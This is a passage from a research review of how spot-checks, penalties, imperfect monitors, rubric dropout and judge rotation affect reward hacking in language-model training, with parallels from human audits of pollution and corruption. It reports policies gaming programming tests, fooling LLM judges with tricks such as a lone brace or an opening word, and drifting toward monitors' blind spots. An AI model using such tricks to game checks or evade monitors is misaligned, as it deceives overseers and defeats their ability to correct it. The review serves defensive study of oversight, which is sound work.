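With the reflected penalty, random checks on a third of passing programs did little or nothing to stop hacking. Targeted checks ended hacking in LeetCode within about ten steps in all three runs, using about half as many checks as the random designs. The number of checks was set as a share of passing answers, so it fell as hacks became rarer and fewer answers passed.

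The difference also carried over to new problems. In LeetCode, 49 to 62% of answers to unseen problems were hacks after training with random group checks, compared with at most 0.3% after training with targeted checks. These figures understate the gap because they count only successful hacks. By the end of training with random group checks, 84 to 95% of programs defined their own tests, including nearly all the correct ones.

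Targeting works because GRPO rewards rare successes most. In a group of 16, a single passing answer gets +3.75 after rescaling, while each of four passing answers gets +1.68 and each of twelve gets +0.56. A check on a group with few passes therefore cancels a larger push towards hacking. Such groups also contained more hacks: in the first five steps in LeetCode, 55 to 63% of targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44 to 46% of random group checks.

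This is some evidence against the theory that checks work because they are unpredictable, since the selection is far from random and works better for that reason. The targeting rule is mechanical, and anyone who knows how many answers passed in each group can predict almost exactly which groups the auditor will check. The policy cannot see those counts while it writes an answer, so it cannot use the rule to anticipate a check.

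A fixed rule for choosing which groups to check can still miss hacks. When caught hacks received only the reward for an honest failure, hacking spread to problems on which most answers passed. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and checking the lowest-pass groups then found no more hacks than checking groups at random. Late in training, the hacking rate was 46% when checks targeted the lowest-pass groups and 42% when groups were chosen at random. With the reflected penalty, hacking collapsed before it could spread this way.

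Even complete coverage did not reliably prevent hacking when the penalty was weak. When the auditor checked every passing program in LeetCode but treated caught hacks as ordinary failures, the hacking rate late in training was 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs. The break-even formula gives a threshold of 1 in this case, so even if a perfect auditor checks everything, hacking earns the same reward as honest failure.

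Random selection worked when the penalty was scaled by $1/p$. In Countdown-Code, a caught hack received −5.94, and late hacking stayed below 1% in all three runs. But these policies' accuracy on unseen problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of policies trained with targeted checks. A related method, from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, checks whole groups at random and scales up the resulting change in the rescaled rewards. It lowered accuracy by 8 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues found no such loss in LeetCode, but accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so the comparison is weak evidence.

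The lost accuracy seems to come from the randomness of the corrections. Checking every output with the reflected penalty, which the random group corrections approximate on average, came within about two points of the accuracy of targeted checking. Li and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by keeping the random corrections but checking low-pass groups more often, though they tried this in only one run.

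Weighting single outputs also works poorly with GRPO's rescaling. Take a Countdown-Code group of four hacks and four honest failures, in which the auditor catches one hack and gives it −5.94. This lowers the group average so much that every other output scores above it. After rescaling, the caught hack gets −2.42 and the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each. With full rescaling, weighted random checks left hacking late in training at 19%. The successful runs subtracted the group average but did not divide by the standard deviation.

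In LeetCode, targeted checks with the reflected penalty succeeded at a 20% check rate but failed at 10%, where late hacking was 40% and 45% in two runs. Multiplying the correction by 3.1 made 10% enough. Random group checks at 10% also worked when corrections were scaled by $1/p$, leaving late hacking at 0.8%. Each fix was tested in only one run, but the random-check result is the most direct evidence that randomly checking a tenth of passing outputs can be enough.

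### Why random checks worked in one study and failed in the other

The break-even formula could explain both the success at 25% and the failure at 33%. With the reflected penalty, the threshold is always one half. If a perfect auditor checks a random third of passing programs in LeetCode, the average hack still earns $3.5 - 0.33 \times 6 = 1.52$, three times what an honest failure earns, so the policy keeps hacking.

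Moya and colleagues weighted each caught hack by $1/p$, where $p$ is the audit probability, and then rescaled the whole correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training step. Lowering the audit probability therefore made the direction of the correction less certain but did not make the correction weaker. In the random checks that worked for Li and colleagues, the corrections also grew as the share of checks fell.

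Targeted checks avoid the threshold in another way. A 33% budget is only an average, and the audit probability is 1 in the groups the auditor selects, which are those where hacking gains most. This may be why a single LeetCode run with targeted checks succeeded even with a penalty of −0.25, for which the formula would require random checks on more than 80% of passing outputs.

This account is an inference from the two papers, and it ignores GRPO's rescaling within groups, which can make it wrong. With a penalty of −11.5 in LeetCode, the threshold is 20%, so random checks at 40% should have been more than enough. But hacking persisted in both runs that checked random groups at that rate. Of two runs that checked single outputs, one suppressed hacking and the other ended with a hacking rate of 13.7%.

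Li and colleagues also tried Moya and colleagues' method in Countdown-Code. They had to adapt it because the original collapsed the policy within one step when training adjusted all of the model's parameters. The adapted version still failed, with late hacking reaching 65% in one run and 15% in another run without the step that protects the acceptance rate. A strong correction is therefore not enough. The digit task was also much simpler than Countdown-Code, with a smaller model and a hack that consisted of copying a hint.

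### What a fallible auditor changes

Both studies used reliable programs as auditors, not people. The digit task had exact answers, and the strong verifiers in LeetCode and Countdown-Code could recognize every hack studied. Li and colleagues warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.

Human reviewers miss some hacks, so the break-even formula includes $s$, the share of hacks a reviewer recognizes when checking them. This is one minus the reviewer's false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs accepted as right). If a reviewer checks 20% of passing programs and recognizes 60% of the hacks among them, $ps = 0.12$. With LeetCode's rewards, the penalty would then have to be below −21.5 to deter hacks.

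People also flag honest work by mistake, and harsh penalties make those false alarms expensive. Let $f$ be the share of correct answers that a reviewer wrongly flags when checking them. If the developer sets the penalty exactly at the break-even level, a correct answer earns on average

$$a - \frac{f}{s}(a-b)$$

The audit probability doesn't affect the result, because rarer checks need proportionally larger penalties. The share of the incentive to solve the problem rather than fail at it that is lost depends only on the ratio of false alarms to detections. A reviewer who recognizes 80% of hacks and flags 8% of correct answers removes a tenth of this incentive, while one who recognizes 50% and flags 25% removes half. If reviewers flag correct answers as often as hacks, no incentive is left.

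Experiments with deliberately unreliable monitors show some of these effects. In *Steering RL Training*, a monitor inspected every program in the LeetCode environment, and each one it flagged as a hack lost 3 points. The experimenters started with correct verdicts and flipped some at random, so that the monitor was right 90% or 70% of the time.

Without a monitor, trained policies hacked on 79% of test problems. The perfect monitor reduced this to about zero. With the 90% monitor the average was 15%, because one of the three runs began hacking widely. This is unsurprising given the break-even formula, since a hack earned $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ on average and an honest failure earned at most 0.5. Wong, Engels and Nanda give the same condition in their diagnosis of that run, writing that the expected reward for hacking must fall below what most incorrect answers earn.

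The results for the 70% monitor fit less well. Its penalties were weaker on average, yet only one penalty run in the whole study ended above 20% hacking. The averages suggest that this was the 90% run just described. With three runs per setting, the difference may be luck. Noise may also have slowed learning in general, including discovery of the hack, since policies trained with less accurate monitors were worse at programming.

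The same study tested screening, which discards flagged outputs instead of penalizing them. Even with a perfect monitor, hacking gradually rose to 0.9%, and attempts to replace the tests kept growing. With imperfect monitors, hacking broke out more often under screening than under penalties. Discarding a hack, like giving it the reward for an ordinary failure, removes the encouragement to hack without discouraging it.

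A language model judge in this study illustrates the trade-off between catching more hacks and raising fewer false alarms. It flagged 85 to 95% of hacks but made many mistakes overall. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection against hacking, but programming performance suffered.

In a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared monitors that make random errors with real monitors, using ten training runs per setting. The real monitors were language model judges and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Simulated monitors with random errors, set to be right 70% or 90% of the time, matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving programming performance. A policy can drift towards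 whatever a real monitor systematically overlooks, which it can't do when the errors have no pattern to learn.

They explain the results for simulated monitors by comparing hacking with an honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking broke out. With a 90% accurate monitor, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 after accounting for false alarms, and a hack earns 0.8. By the same arithmetic, with a 70% accurate monitor an honest attempt earns 0.65 and a hack earns 1.4. The two earn the same when accuracy is about 83%. This comparison makes weak monitors look more effective than the comparison with honest failure does. It applies only if the policy has to choose between solving the problem and hacking, and can't do both.

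It suggests that setting problems the policy can solve honestly also makes hacking less attractive. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how accurate it would stay during training. Four language model judges scored about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once a policy was training against them. Training against one judge could also make other judges less accurate. In three runs where one judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges on the same outputs fell by 30 to 34%, although the policy had never trained against them.

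In human spot-checks, the source of reviewers' mistakes therefore matters as much as their number. Lapses of attention resemble flipped verdicts in that they weaken the penalty for every hack alike, and a developer can compensate with more checks or harsher penalties. A reassuring explanation that fools most reviewers exploits a bias they share. It lowers $s$ only for the outputs that contain it, so training will favour those outputs.

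Wong and colleagues found that light or infrequent penalties failed to prevent hacking. Penalties that dominated the reward suppressed it more often, but they also increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. If an auditor checks a random fraction $p$ of outputs and scales each penalty by $1/p$, the average penalty is the same as if the auditor checked everything. Checking fewer outputs this way saves labour, but it does not reduce the average incentive to fool the auditor.

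Improving the auditor helped more. In one experiment, a judge read every biography that policies wrote for a task rewarding detail as well as accuracy. The policies learned to invent facts, and a basic judge had no effect on this. Using a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging, and easier subjects together reduced the rate of this hacking by 86 percentage points.

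## Does changing the evaluator or the criteria during training help?

Changing the criteria at random during training has slowed reward hacking without stopping it. Teaching the evaluator about the tricks the policy actually uses has worked better, though it can also go wrong. Random changes, such as randomly leaving out half the criteria or assigning a different judge each day, don't depend on what the policy does. Adaptive changes use information about how the policy earns its score, as when a developer retrains a reward model on tricks that people have just caught.

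### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gold score peaked and then fell under a language model judge. They tested a remedy called Rubric Dropout. Their training rubrics contain 27 to 30 criteria on average. At each step, the method leaves out a random share of them, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The next time the prompt comes up, the method makes a new random selection of criteria. The judge stays the same.

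Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger gold judge used complete rubrics to grade the policy's answers to new prompts. The table gives the gold judge's scores for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Science, peak | Science, late | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
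| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Dropout helped mostly after the gold score peaked. By step 600, the gold score on the science task had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 with half dropped, so about three quarters of the decline remained even in the best case. Choosing criteria at random does not correct a judge that is too generous on all of them. Late in training, the judge still wrongly credited the policy with 29.5% of the criteria, according to the gold judge, compared with 37.3% without dropout.

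Dropout did more than slow training, since the policies still earned about as much reward on the full training rubrics. The gap in gold scores persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the runs to two full passes through the data. They also compared the runs at points where the training judge overrated answers to the same degree, where the gold scores would match if dropout only postponed the same decline. With 40% of the medical criteria wrongly credited, the gold score was 31.3% with half the criteria dropped and 28.5% without dropout.

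Averaging can't explain the gain, because every criterion keeps its relative weight over many draws, apart from the effects of GRPO's rescaling. What changes is the noise. Let $\ell_k$ be the number of points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's total lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k \ell_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 for the first answer and 1.6 for the second. Dropout therefore makes a trick that satisfies one criterion harder to learn than an answer that is better on many criteria. Ordinary noise in judgments doesn't have this effect. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

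By the same formula, dropout should fail against a trick that satisfies many criteria at once, because such a trick has the same low variance as a good answer. Rubrics often repeat a requirement, so one trick can satisfy several criteria. One medical rubric, about a common elbow injury in small children, has three criteria that all require the answer to mention how rare the injury becomes after about age five. If $r$ such near-duplicates drop out independently, each with probability $f$, the requirement disappears with probability only $f^r$, which is one time in eight for three criteria and $f = 0.5$. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria in advance and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half the time.

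Block Dropout had higher late gold scores than independent dropout in all six combinations of task and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, the only setting with repeated runs, and both Block Dropout runs there (25.1% and 25.9%) scored between the two independent dropout runs (23.1% and 26.2%). Random variation between runs could therefore explain all the gains from blocks, as well as the gains from independent dropout on the medical task, which never exceeded 3 points. It is less likely to explain the gains of 6 to 7 points on the science task.

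Yang and colleagues also tried an adaptive method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most. It finished 1.2 points below the run with no intervention. The difference may also be due to luck. Another plausible explanation is that the method responds to the policy without new information about which answers are good, so it may add pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

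### Combining and rotating judges

Work on using several evaluators at once began with reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimized against the lowest of their scores, or lowered the score when the models disagreed, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such cautious combinations can reduce over-optimization substantially, particularly when the training labels are noisy. This fits the idea that accidental errors differ between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that these ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. All the models in an ensemble may make the same errors on outputs unlike those in the training data.

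These results are also relevant to judge rotation, which fewer experiments have tested directly. Rotation rewards the judges' average score, so an answer that convinces every judge earns full reward, just as it would if the developer required unanimous approval.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how easily a policy can find such answers. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The model answered without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed flat.

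Judges that had played no part in the training also became easier to fool. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. The rate rose from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. Zhou then rewarded the policy only when three judges from different model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) all approved its answer. The three judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before this training and 73% afterwards. The errors had become convincing in general, since the rate also rose from 56% to 85% for a fourth judge that the policy had never trained against.

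Changing how the judge works helped far more than adding judges. A judge told to recompute the solution accepted 72% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. In another set of training runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and then compared the two. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

This remedy works only when a question has one checkable answer and the judge can find it. On programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge worse. For open-ended tasks, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a weaker benefit from judges that reason before scoring. Policies trained against small reasoning judges reached a higher peak score from a gold-standard judge and showed less severe reward hacking, but they still got worse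 as training went on.

### Do hacks carry over from one judge to another?

Some hacks spread less widely than those in Zhou's experiments. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen policies on the same kind of problem against one judge at a time, then showed the wrong answers that had fooled that judge to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. Wang scored the results from 0, if the Llama judge accepted these answers no more often than ordinary wrong answers, to 1, if it accepted them all.

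Errors that fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other, so they hardly carried over. Errors that fooled Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored between 0.07 and 0.36. Perhaps an error has to be more generally convincing to fool a better judge, although the results for the largest judge include some correct answers that the scoring script misread.

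Judges of similar size also differed in how far a policy could fool them. Against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy reached 0.37 on the same scale with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo. Across the twelve policy-judge pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end. A developer with access to all three large judges might therefore gain more by using the best one than by rotating among them.

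Cruder flaws vary just as much between judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that an opening word such as "Solution" can get a pass from many strong judges. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 14 such tricks. Answering with a single opening brace worked on 85% of problems with one judge, 63% with another and 13% with a third. With a fourth judge, xVerify, no trick worked on more than 0.4% of problems.

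A judge's flaw matters only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the exposure of a trick as

$$N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 here), $\hat p$ is how often the policy produces the trick before training, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on it. Their small policy almost never produced these tricks by itself, so they planted them in its earlier training data. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy went on to exploit at least one trick. The one it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six.

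This formula gives a rough estimate of what rotation could do. Suppose the policy answers with a lone brace 4% of the time and is trained with the judge that accepts it on 63% of problems. The exposure is then about 6.5 rewarded answers per step. Rotating that judge with xVerify and the judge that accepts the brace on 13% of problems would lower the average acceptance rate to about 25% and the exposure to 2.6. The time before exploitation began was inversely proportional to exposure, so exploitation would take about two and a half times as long to start.

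Rotating the judges might prevent the exploit from starting at all. The policy gains from the brace only if judges accept it more often than its other answers, and on hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers early in training. Rotation would cut the brace's advantage from over 40 percentage points to about 5, but only because the other two judges mostly reject it. If the judge that accepts the brace on 85% of problems joined the rotation instead, the brace would keep a substantial advantage.

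Banning a trick after the policy had exploited it delayed further exploitation only slightly. Lyu and colleagues tested this very narrow kind of adaptive change by repeating two 300-step runs with a rule against the trick that the policy had exploited first. In each run the policy switched to a different trick, and the first exploitation came 10 or 20 steps later than before.

### Training an auditor on deliberate hacks

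A broader kind of adaptive change starts by deliberately searching for hacks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. A "hacker" model earns reward for scoring highly on a fixed reward model and for escaping detection. An auditor, a small network that takes the reward model's internal activity as input, learns to distinguish the hacker's outputs from good answers. The auditor is retrained whenever the hacker evades it too often, and its training includes old hacks so that it can still detect them.

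The auditor then stops learning, and the real policy begins to train. Its reward is

$$R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its score, and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues compared this method with an ensemble of separately trained reward models and with a single reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

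| | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34% | 68% | 50% | 43% | 36% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the tests in programming tasks | 4% | 57% | 41% | 32% | 18% |

The ensemble had more evaluators but no information about hacks. The other two methods used what the hacker had found, and both did better than the ensemble on every measure. This suggests that adapting to discovered hacks helps more than variety alone. Unlike the ensemble, the auditor also preserved nearly all of the helpfulness gained from ordinary training.

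The auditor's lead over the retrained reward model more likely comes from better evidence than from continuous auditing during training, which is the explanation Beigi and colleagues give. Both evaluators are fixed by the time the policy trains against them, so they are equally predictable. But the reward model gave high-scoring hacks an average of 0.89 and genuine answers 0.91, while the auditor, which used the reward model's internal activity, gave the hacks an average of 0.21 and the genuine answers 0.89.

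The method depends on which hacks the hacker finds. An auditor trained on flattery also recognized padded answers, and one trained on padded answers recognized flattery, but both did little better than chance on programming hacks. The policy's hacking may transfer more widely than the auditor's detection, since training a hacker only to game programming tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 59%.

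### Relabelling the policy's latest outputs

Human spot-checks can also provide information about new hacks, because people judge what the policy is writing now. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new, much smaller reward model learned from those choices. The policy then trained against the new reward model.

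Over-optimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance if the policy had restarted from the original model.

Part of the improvement came from fresher labels. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the latest comparisons resisted over-optimization much better than the first-round model, even though it had no more training data. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. Averaging the scores of the successive reward models was not clearly better than using only the newest one. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

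Better labels did not fix a policy that had already learned to hack the reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model and training it against the improved reward model solved the problem. Spot-checks that begin late may therefore improve the reward model without fixing the policy.

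Retraining can even make matters worse, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue. They ask what a policy would maximize if it took into account that its outputs will become training data for the next reward model. The answer is

$$r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $r$ is the current reward model's score. $I$ is the shift in the reward model's parameters from training it on a little more of answer $y$, and $\bar g$ is the direction of shift that would most increase the scores of the policy's outputs. The second term is positive if training on $y$ would raise the policy's future scores and negative if it would lower them. If the reward model overrates an answer, fresh labels will tend to lower the scores of such answers, so the second term penalizes that answer.

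Standard training leaves out this term, so the policy fills the next round's data with answers that the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on such data can reinforce the errors instead of correcting them. In their small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Adding an approximation of the missing term as a penalty prevented the collapse in toy problems and in a 1-billion-parameter language model.

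Their analysis assumes that the reward model trains only on the current policy's outputs. Pooling labels from every round keeps older, more ordinary answers in the data, which may be one reason pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

Reviewers who check only the policy's latest outputs will also rarely see good types of answer that the reward model underrates, because the policy stops producing them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) therefore proposes giving extra weight to outputs that have become rare. Choosing the outputs on which several reward models disagree may not help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which this worked no better than choosing at random. If all the reward models share an error, they will not disagree about it, but reviewers can still find it in a random sample.

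## What do surprise inspections and inspector rotation show among people?

When inspections are a surprise, people can't limit their good behavior to the times they are being watched. Field studies give weaker support to the broader belief that unpredictability keeps people honest. Some of the largest effects came from audits that people knew were coming, and when a regulator in India doubled its factory inspections by adding random ones, compliance barely improved. Results depended more on whether inspectors could recognize and prove a violation, and on how much the violator stood to lose.

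### Air monitors on a published schedule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces limits on fine particles in outdoor air. According to its 1993 figures, a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day, so the agency let many sites run one day in six. It published the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements of the air around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013 to find out what happened on the other five days.

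Pollution was steady across the five unmonitored days and 1.6% lower on the monitored day. The average gap is small because most counties were usually at little risk of exceeding the legal limit. When a county's particle readings had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, the gap was over 7%, and when they were far below the limit, there was no gap. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because Zou also found no gap around sites that ran every day or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared, although the national monitoring schedule continued.

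Zou doubts that factories coordinated this among themselves, since they rarely see last month's readings. Local governments do see them and can issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The difference is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it suggests that some officials timed warnings to the monitoring schedule.

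The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reported larger gaps. At sites that ran every third day, where Zou had found no significant difference, pollution was about 9% higher on the days off. It was also about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so the sampling schedule can't explain the second gap. The inspectors say local agencies may switch monitors off when they expect high pollution, though they found no proof of malice at any particular site.

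The EPA has agreed to share the monitoring schedule only with the state, local and tribal agencies that run the monitors, and with their laboratories. This hides the schedule from factories, but if Zou is right about local governments, some of the people with the most reason to exploit it will still have it.

A foreseeable check can greatly reduce corruption for a time. Puerto Rico's government has routinely audited its municipalities since the 1950s and publishes the findings, according to *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009). *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compared municipalities audited just before an election with those audited after one. Corruption was about 67% lower in the first group. In later audits, however, those municipalities were no less corrupt than the rest, even though their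 mayors had won re-election more often. The audits had helped voters choose mayors who behaved well when an audit was due before an election.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government designed its audits to be unpredictable. From 2003, its comptroller's office chose municipalities in a public draw, using the same machinery as the national lottery, and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two. The average municipality had a 1.3% chance of being chosen in any one draw. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged by state from 8.6% in Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors could not work out the odds for a full term, even if they knew the odds for the next draw, because the number of draws varied with the federal budget, from one to seven a year.

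*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities selected in later rounds of an audit lottery, some of which had been audited before and some of which had not. Auditors found 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities. Both groups had faced the same odds of selection, so the difference is the effect of a past audit. It does not measure how much the lottery deterred corruption across all municipalities.

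Avis and colleagues think that being audited taught mayors that audits were a more serious risk than they had assumed. News of audits in neighbouring municipalities had a similar effect. Each additional neighbour with a past audit reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

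Fear of punishment seems to explain most of the result. A past audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by about 20%, and in a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, legal consequences accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption. In simulations with that model, raising the audit probability by 10% reduced corruption by 9 to 15%, and raising the legal penalties by 10% reduced it by about 10%. The break-even formula for reward hacking has the same structure, since it multiplies the chance of a check by the size of the penalty.

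In a separate experiment, reported in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) worked with the comptroller's office to select 120 municipalities at random. Their mayors received a letter announcing that auditors would visit 30 of the 120 a year later, which raised their annual audit risk to about 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. The experiment is the closest counterpart among people to a random spot-check with a known audit probability, and its effect varied widely with what the auditors were checking.

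| Activity | Effect of the higher audit risk | Possible punishment | Evidence available to auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Share of purchases with signs of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points | Dismissal, fines, prison | A document for every step |
| Health care | No detectable effect | Dismissal at most | Patients' word against the staff's |
| Cash benefits for poor families | No detectable effect | – | Family size and income, which neighbours can see anyway |

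Families and officials were already following the rules for cash benefits, so extra audits had little to improve. In health care, however, patients reported missing doctors and clinics closed during opening hours, but staff could deny these reports and the auditors had no way to verify them. In the terms used for reward hacking, $p$ had risen fivefold while $s$, the chance that a check recognizes the problem and leads to a penalty, stayed close to zero. A spot-check of a medical summary has the same weakness if the reviewer cannot tell whether a claim is true.

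Even for purchasing, the benefit may be smaller than it looks. The audits covered only federal money, and Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that officials moved their corruption to other funds or postponed it until the risk of an audit returned to normal.

### An audit that everyone expected

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) helps show whether audits need surprise to work, because it studied audits announced in advance. It covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant. The chance of a government audit was normally about 4%, but in one group of villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Only the assignment of villages to this group was random.

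To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig sample holes in the finished roads, estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the roads contained, and compare the cost of those materials with the village's accounts. The villagers heard nothing about this survey until the engineers arrived. Much like a gold score in training experiments, it was therefore an independent measure that nobody had tried to satisfy.

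In villages with the normal audit risk, 27.7% of the spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Most of the theft continued even when every village was audited, because the auditors rarely found proof of it. They reported some problem in 90% of villages, but usually a procedural one, such as an improper tender or a missing receipt. The audits worked best on village heads who faced re-election within two years, because they had more to lose from a bad report read out at a public meeting. Olken estimated that missing spending in their villages would fall to about 6%.

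Officials also found a benefit that the auditors did not examine. Close or distant relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on an audited road than on an unaudited one. About 30% of all households had such work. Olken considers innocent explanations, such as relatives working harder, but finds some evidence for favouritism. Relatives of village officials were more likely to get the better-paid jobs, and the audits did not similarly increase hiring of other well-connected villagers.

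### Random visits and informed visits

The Brazilian and Indonesian studies compare more auditing with less, but a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors also has to decide where to send them. Random assignment did badly in an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The sample contained 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in such experiments. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for the treatment group and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

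When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. According to a 2014 version of the paper, one reason is that the regulator imposed serious costs almost entirely on extreme polluters, which random visits were less likely to reach. The average inspection therefore cost plants about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group.

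The regulator did this with poor information about how much each plant was polluting, so targeting did not have to be accurate to work better than random selection. Targeted checks also worked better than random ones in the LeetCode experiments.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses an example about speeding to show that whether inspectors should reveal where they will be depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains $5 from speeding over each mile. If the fine is $100 and the patrols are secret, speeding costs $10 a mile on average, so a driver who weighs the averages obeys the limit everywhere. If the police announced the patrols, the driver would speed on the other 90 miles. But if the fine is only $30, speeding costs $3 a mile on average under secret patrols, so they deter no speeding. Announcing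 them would prevent speeding on the 10 patrolled miles.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning very hard may give up if the exam could cover anything, so a teacher should tell them exactly what it will cover. For students who learn easily, it is better to keep the questions secret, because they will study the whole syllabus. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), extends the argument to tax offices with few auditors, which may do better to announce the items they will certainly check.

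Secrecy therefore works only above the break-even point. This qualifies the earlier warning against checking only summaries of cancer trials. If reviewers have too little time and the penalty is too weak for random checks to work anywhere, careful summaries of cancer trials may be the best result available. A developer can raise the penalty as far as possible without disrupting the training run, an option the police usually lack.

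### Who chooses the inspector

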